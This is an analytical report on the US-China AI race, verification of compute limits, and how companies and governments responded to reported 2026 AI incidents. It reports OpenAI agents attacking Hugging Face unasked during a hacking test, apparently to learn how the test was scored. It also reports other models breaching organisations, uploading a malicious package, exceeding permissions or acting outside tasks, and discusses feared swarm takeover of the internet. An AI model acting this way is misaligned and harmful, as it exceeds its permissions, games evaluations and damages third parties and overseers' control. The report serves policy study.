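| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, *m* = 4 | Chance of disaster, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 80% |
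| **0.5** | 40% | 58% |
| **1** | 15% | 18% |

In these examples, states take much less risk when they learn that their capabilities are far apart than when they learn that they are evenly matched. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which both states' capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own. Public information makes the race safer on average, except when the race is highly decisive.

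They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search among many ideas. If developers can reach AGI mainly by scaling up current methods, publishing evidence that China has caught up could be dangerous. If AGI needs a breakthrough, more openness about capabilities should usually help.

In the model, it also isn't enough for the leader to be careful, because the race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety. For instance, the loser's technology could still cause a disaster.

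### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24 reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first exchange that September, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and another round of talks in November.

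The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept using "artificial intelligence". China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, whereas Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

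On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

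The channel also depends on laws within each country. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Without such a federal law, American officials could be slow to learn of an incident they had promised to report.

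Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to define which operations the agreement covers and how much a human must do, since an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still technically involved.

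The two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to udn. Neither appears to have published an account of it by 3 December. Their militaries met twice in November, once to discuss crisis communication and once about unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

These agreements show that the rivals can cooperate on some dangers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree to. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

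Even modest talks may provide useful information. Former American officials argue that such talks show Washington what China has achieved and which risks it faces, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

### Do export controls buy time for safety?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using them in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company concerned has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

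American policy has not been consistent. The government lets China buy some of Nvidia's H200s, which are older but still powerful chips, and Trump has suggested that the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

Supporters of the controls can point to Liang, who said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If the controls lengthen the American lead, they give American developers more time to be careful, but this helps safety only if developers use the time that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow American progress without giving up the country's lead. Bessent's demand that the United States stay ahead includes no such slowdown.

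Export controls could also make China more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the two rivals are only moderately hostile or if the trailing state is not very capable. But when hostility is high, a larger gap can increase the risk, according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Export controls may increase both the gap and the hostility, so their net effect on safety is uncertain.

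### Could each side check on the other?

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. Both are hard to hide completely. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could use this to enforce a limit on training:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
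2. The developer keeps a record of the training run that should have produced those snapshots.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run to check that the record is true.
4. Authorities track who owns advanced chips, so that nobody can build a large secret supply.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

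Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's models with an eighth of the computing power. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones. Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count.

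Enemies have solved a similar problem before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

Several things made the treaty verifiable. The missiles were large, and each side told the other how many it had and where they were. The ban was total, so even one missile found after the deadline was a violation, and inspectors didn't need to count the rest. Both sides also accepted short-notice inspections.

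The hardest problem was at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, where the Soviet Union made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory, measured what came out, and could X-ray the containers. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

Inspections seem to have helped keep countries in compliance with arms treaties. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after signing it.

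The comparison with AI is limited, though, because each side in 1987 kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. If AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage, one hidden training run might matter far more, and each country would want stricter checks than the missile treaty required.

Negotiations over the missiles also took six years, including a Soviet walkout that lasted more than a year. Governments may not have that long with AI. But engineers in both countries could build and test the monitoring equipment before their leaders agree to use it, so a later agreement would not have to wait for the technology.

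## Did the warnings of 2026 change what institutions do?

The argument for hope is that clear signs of danger will probably lead decision-makers to take adequate safety measures. For years nobody could test this, because AI systems weren't capable enough to frighten the people in charge. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real organisations. The companies that had built the agents admitted it, and their leaders soon began talking about slowing down.

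### The incidents and how they came to light

Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, without being asked to, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei likened the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet.

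Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published their full accounts on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest problem at least three months late. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident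 in September. That month OpenAI also reported that an agent had got access to a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI took about five days to make the incident public.

Hugging Face could raise the alarm quickly because it was the victim. In the other cases, the public mostly depended on developers to report their own incidents. Developers seem to have become faster at this, but we know only about the incidents they chose to disclose. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry. A company that searched its old tests less thoroughly, or kept quiet about what it found, would have fewer publicly known incidents than Anthropic or OpenAI.

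Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites an Anthropic report about users in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for research that could help make bioweapons. It also mentions Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who warned in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

### How companies and the White House responded

The table lists the main responses up to early December. All of them were voluntary.

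| Date in 2026 | Response | Unilateral or joint? | Verified? | Temporary or lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **18 August** | OpenAI announces a pause in some training of its latest models | Unilateral | Self-reported | Temporary: two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| **31 August** | Anthropic announces that it has paused its riskier training environments and stopped outside tests of hacking skills | Unilateral | Self-reported | Temporary: several weeks for the training environments |
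| **12 September** | Amodei's first essay commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Unilateral, then matched by OpenAI | Partly, by METR | Lasting so far |
| **By 25 September** | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unilateral | Self-reported | Temporary |
| **28 September** | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unilateral | Press reports | Unclear |
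| **29 September** | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Joint: six companies and the president | Text public, compliance unverified | No end date |
| **30 November** | Amodei's second essay announces a delay to Anthropic's next model and a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Unilateral | Self-reported | Delay temporary, wait experimental |
| **30 November** | OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on superintelligence | Unilateral call for joint standards | Outsiders can't check its figures | A proposal only |

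The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The source for GPT-6.1 Astra is Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In OpenAI's internal safety tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest act of restraint on the list, because OpenAI gave up a release it had planned. A pause in training is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't see which work stopped or whether the company would otherwise have done it in those weeks.

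The accord has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it, so it reached companies that had made few promises on their own. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that already had auditors and a safety committee would have little to change.

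### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer lets embedded evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
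2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. Amodei thinks they would make any promise to slow down verifiable, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. That precedent is also a warning, because bank regulators had plenty of powers before 2008 and often failed to use them.

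He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can now see in detail from the models what can go wrong, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

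This is a reasonable argument about research, but it leaves out the other uses of a pause. A pause in 2023 could have given governments time to pass laws and build monitoring equipment, neither of which requires a dangerous model to study. The argument also implies that the best time to slow down comes late, when the systems are valuable and the companies have the most to lose by stopping.

The other leaders agreed quickly. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman endorsed pacing the same afternoon and Demis Hassabis that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The endorsements themselves required nothing of the companies, which, Berkowitz pointed out, had yet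 to agree on what "slow" meant. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz added that talking about safety might be the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules written by somebody else.

### Five principles for a law

By 30 November, Amodei was asking the government to compel what he had earlier wanted companies to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe what each would involve:

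1. **Risk assessment.** Developers examine the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, internal use or training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
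5. **Pacing.** Developers have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Amodei's essay proposes a power to block models that goes well beyond Anthropic's leaked October draft, which covered only imminent disasters and required a judge's approval. But the essay is an outline, not legal text like the draft, so Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what the company wants.

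Thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts it would constrain developers. Leading developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. A company that cared only about appearances could also write a risk report that looked fine. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

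Thezvi has a similar complaint about evaluators' access. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges like those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Thezvi calls both Anthropic's original commitment and OpenAI's excellent, but says that neither company has delivered all the access it promised. He thinks the main reason is to protect trade secrets. If so, even a company with nothing shameful to hide has a motive to keep evaluators away from its most important research.

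### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise over time. They argued that makers might be unable to control an AI system they could no longer understand, even if it wanted exactly what they intended. They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass a new capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

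They favour measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives a probability of one in eight to each word that comes next, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI has published its figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because a developer could make a model much more capable by teaching it to reason for longer, and a limit on perplexity alone would not detect the change. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

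Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two proposals of 30 November and finds that they differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants the law to decide, while Altman and Brockman describe standards that developers would agree among themselves. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei did, however, welcome the publication of the perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure.

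### How much did Anthropic give up?

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first big stage in building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

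A six-week delay is large compared with the gaps between competitors. Amodei says leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks. He puts the Chinese developers six to 12 months behind, so if every American company waited six weeks, the United States would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead.

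Six weeks without the new model would also cost Anthropic money. If the model would have raised the company's revenue of $69 billion a year by a quarter from the day it came out, the loss would be about $2 billion. Anthropic can easily afford this, but few companies give up $2 billion just for appearances.

The six-week delay is small, though, compared with what Amodei says safety requires. He hoped for an extra year or two.

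The 14-day wait is even smaller. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Two weeks is a sixth of that interval, whereas the 60–90 days that Amodei proposes for a law would take up most or all of it. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model while they wait. If so, the rule delays only their access to the new model's improvements.

How Anthropic uses the time matters as much as how long it has. According to Mathur, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has set up tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic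 vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the use of a frontier model inside the company. This is a useful precedent because much of the danger from recursive self-improvement would arise before a model reached customers.

### What carried on as before

Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, later that month. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another on Google's site on 18 November. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* in The Free Press Journal, Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and already replaced Argon.

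Counting models somewhat exaggerates the pace, because Neon is mainly a cheaper and faster alternative to Carbon, but the best models did improve. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. In November, Neon scored 61 points and ranked only third, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). Unless the firm changed the index between those dates, at least three models passed the September record within two months.

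Google also reported that in its own safety tests, Neon took actions outside its assigned task in 0.09% of cases. If that rate held in ordinary use, a model carrying out a million tasks a day would do this about 900 times a day. Nobody outside Google had verified the figure when Mediasat reported it. Google does not appear to have announced a delay of its own, although Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay. The same is true of Musk's xAI.

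Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed its next model. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI defended their continued releases by saying they planned to moderate the pace of the work, not stop it. They had said so from the start, so they didn't break a promise by releasing these models. But customers may never notice a delay to pretraining if the companies keep releasing improved versions of existing models.

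The day after OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, Altman spoke at an Amazon conference in Las Vegas. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said that AI progress had accelerated in 2026, that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Wanting both limits and faster progress is consistent if the limits are still far away. But OpenAI is asking for a lot of trust when it expects to build something that smart and has not said where the limit should be.

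Governments changed less than companies did. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. The EU gained the power to fine developers in August, but legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the incidents can't have caused it. Britain's amendment on AI incidents was still before Parliament, and the US–China alert channel doesn't restrict development.

### Learning, posing or stuck

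Perhaps institutions do learn once harm is visible. Before the incidents, on 5 June, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, and four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to a timeline by The Next Web. Anthropic announced no pause of its own. After the attack on Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work within weeks. Real harm seems to have prompted action from companies that had mostly responded to forecasts with statements.

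But the companies that slowed down were the ones whose own models had caused trouble. OpenAI had the worst incident and paused most drastically. Google and xAI, which have disclosed nothing comparable, seem to have carried on. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it, but there is little sign that the others did. If companies learn mainly from their own accidents, each must have one first, which is dangerous because the worst accident might be impossible to recover from.

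A more cynical explanation is that the companies are making gestures while they continue to race. They chose measures that were mostly short, that outsiders could hardly check and that let them keep selling. They also had elections to think about, and in Anthropic's case a share sale. The weakness of this explanation is that some of the measures hurt the companies commercially. OpenAI shelved a model and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed a model less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had strong reasons to please investors.

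It is also possible that the companies want restraint but can't sustain it alone. Martin thinks they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI shares fell in the days after the September endorsements. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September it also asked for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

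This explanation best fits the size of the measures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer can be only as safe as its lead allows, and both companies stopped for weeks in a race where the gaps are months. The explanation fits Google and xAI less well. A company that wanted restraint but couldn't hold back for long without falling behind might still have stopped for a few weeks, or at least said what it would do if others joined in.

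Racing behind a show of concern and being unable to stop alone look much the same while nobody else slows down. They should look different in 2027:

| What to watch | If institutions are learning | If companies are making gestures | If companies can't hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's next model** | Training starts only when the safeguards are ready, even if that means more delay | Training starts in January regardless | Training starts in January unless rivals slow down too |
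| **The 14-day wait** | Anthropic lengthens it, and others copy it | It stays short or lapses | It gets longer only if rivals accept the same wait |
| **A strict federal bill** | Congress passes it with broad support | Companies praise it in public and weaken it in private | Companies back even the parts that cost them money |
| **Several months without an incident** | The safety measures stay in place | They fade | They fade unless a law or a verified agreement holds them up |

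Rivals' responses to Anthropic may be the earliest useful evidence. Amodei hopes other companies will copy what Anthropic has done. If OpenAI, Google or xAI postpones a model in early 2027 and lets evaluators confirm it, it will be much harder to argue that the warnings produced only gestures. If none of them does, they may never have wanted to slow down, or a six-week delay by one company may be too little to reassure the rest. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken his staff through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry, but expects that getting every frontier developer to agree will be very hard.

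A federal law would avoid that problem, and one may become more likely once the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Legislators will have stricter options than Amodei's, including a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to the second essay. However, President Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

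Amodei estimates that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. The Montreal Protocol was signed 28 months after the ozone hole was reported. If a response to the attack on Hugging Face took as long, it would arrive in November 2028.
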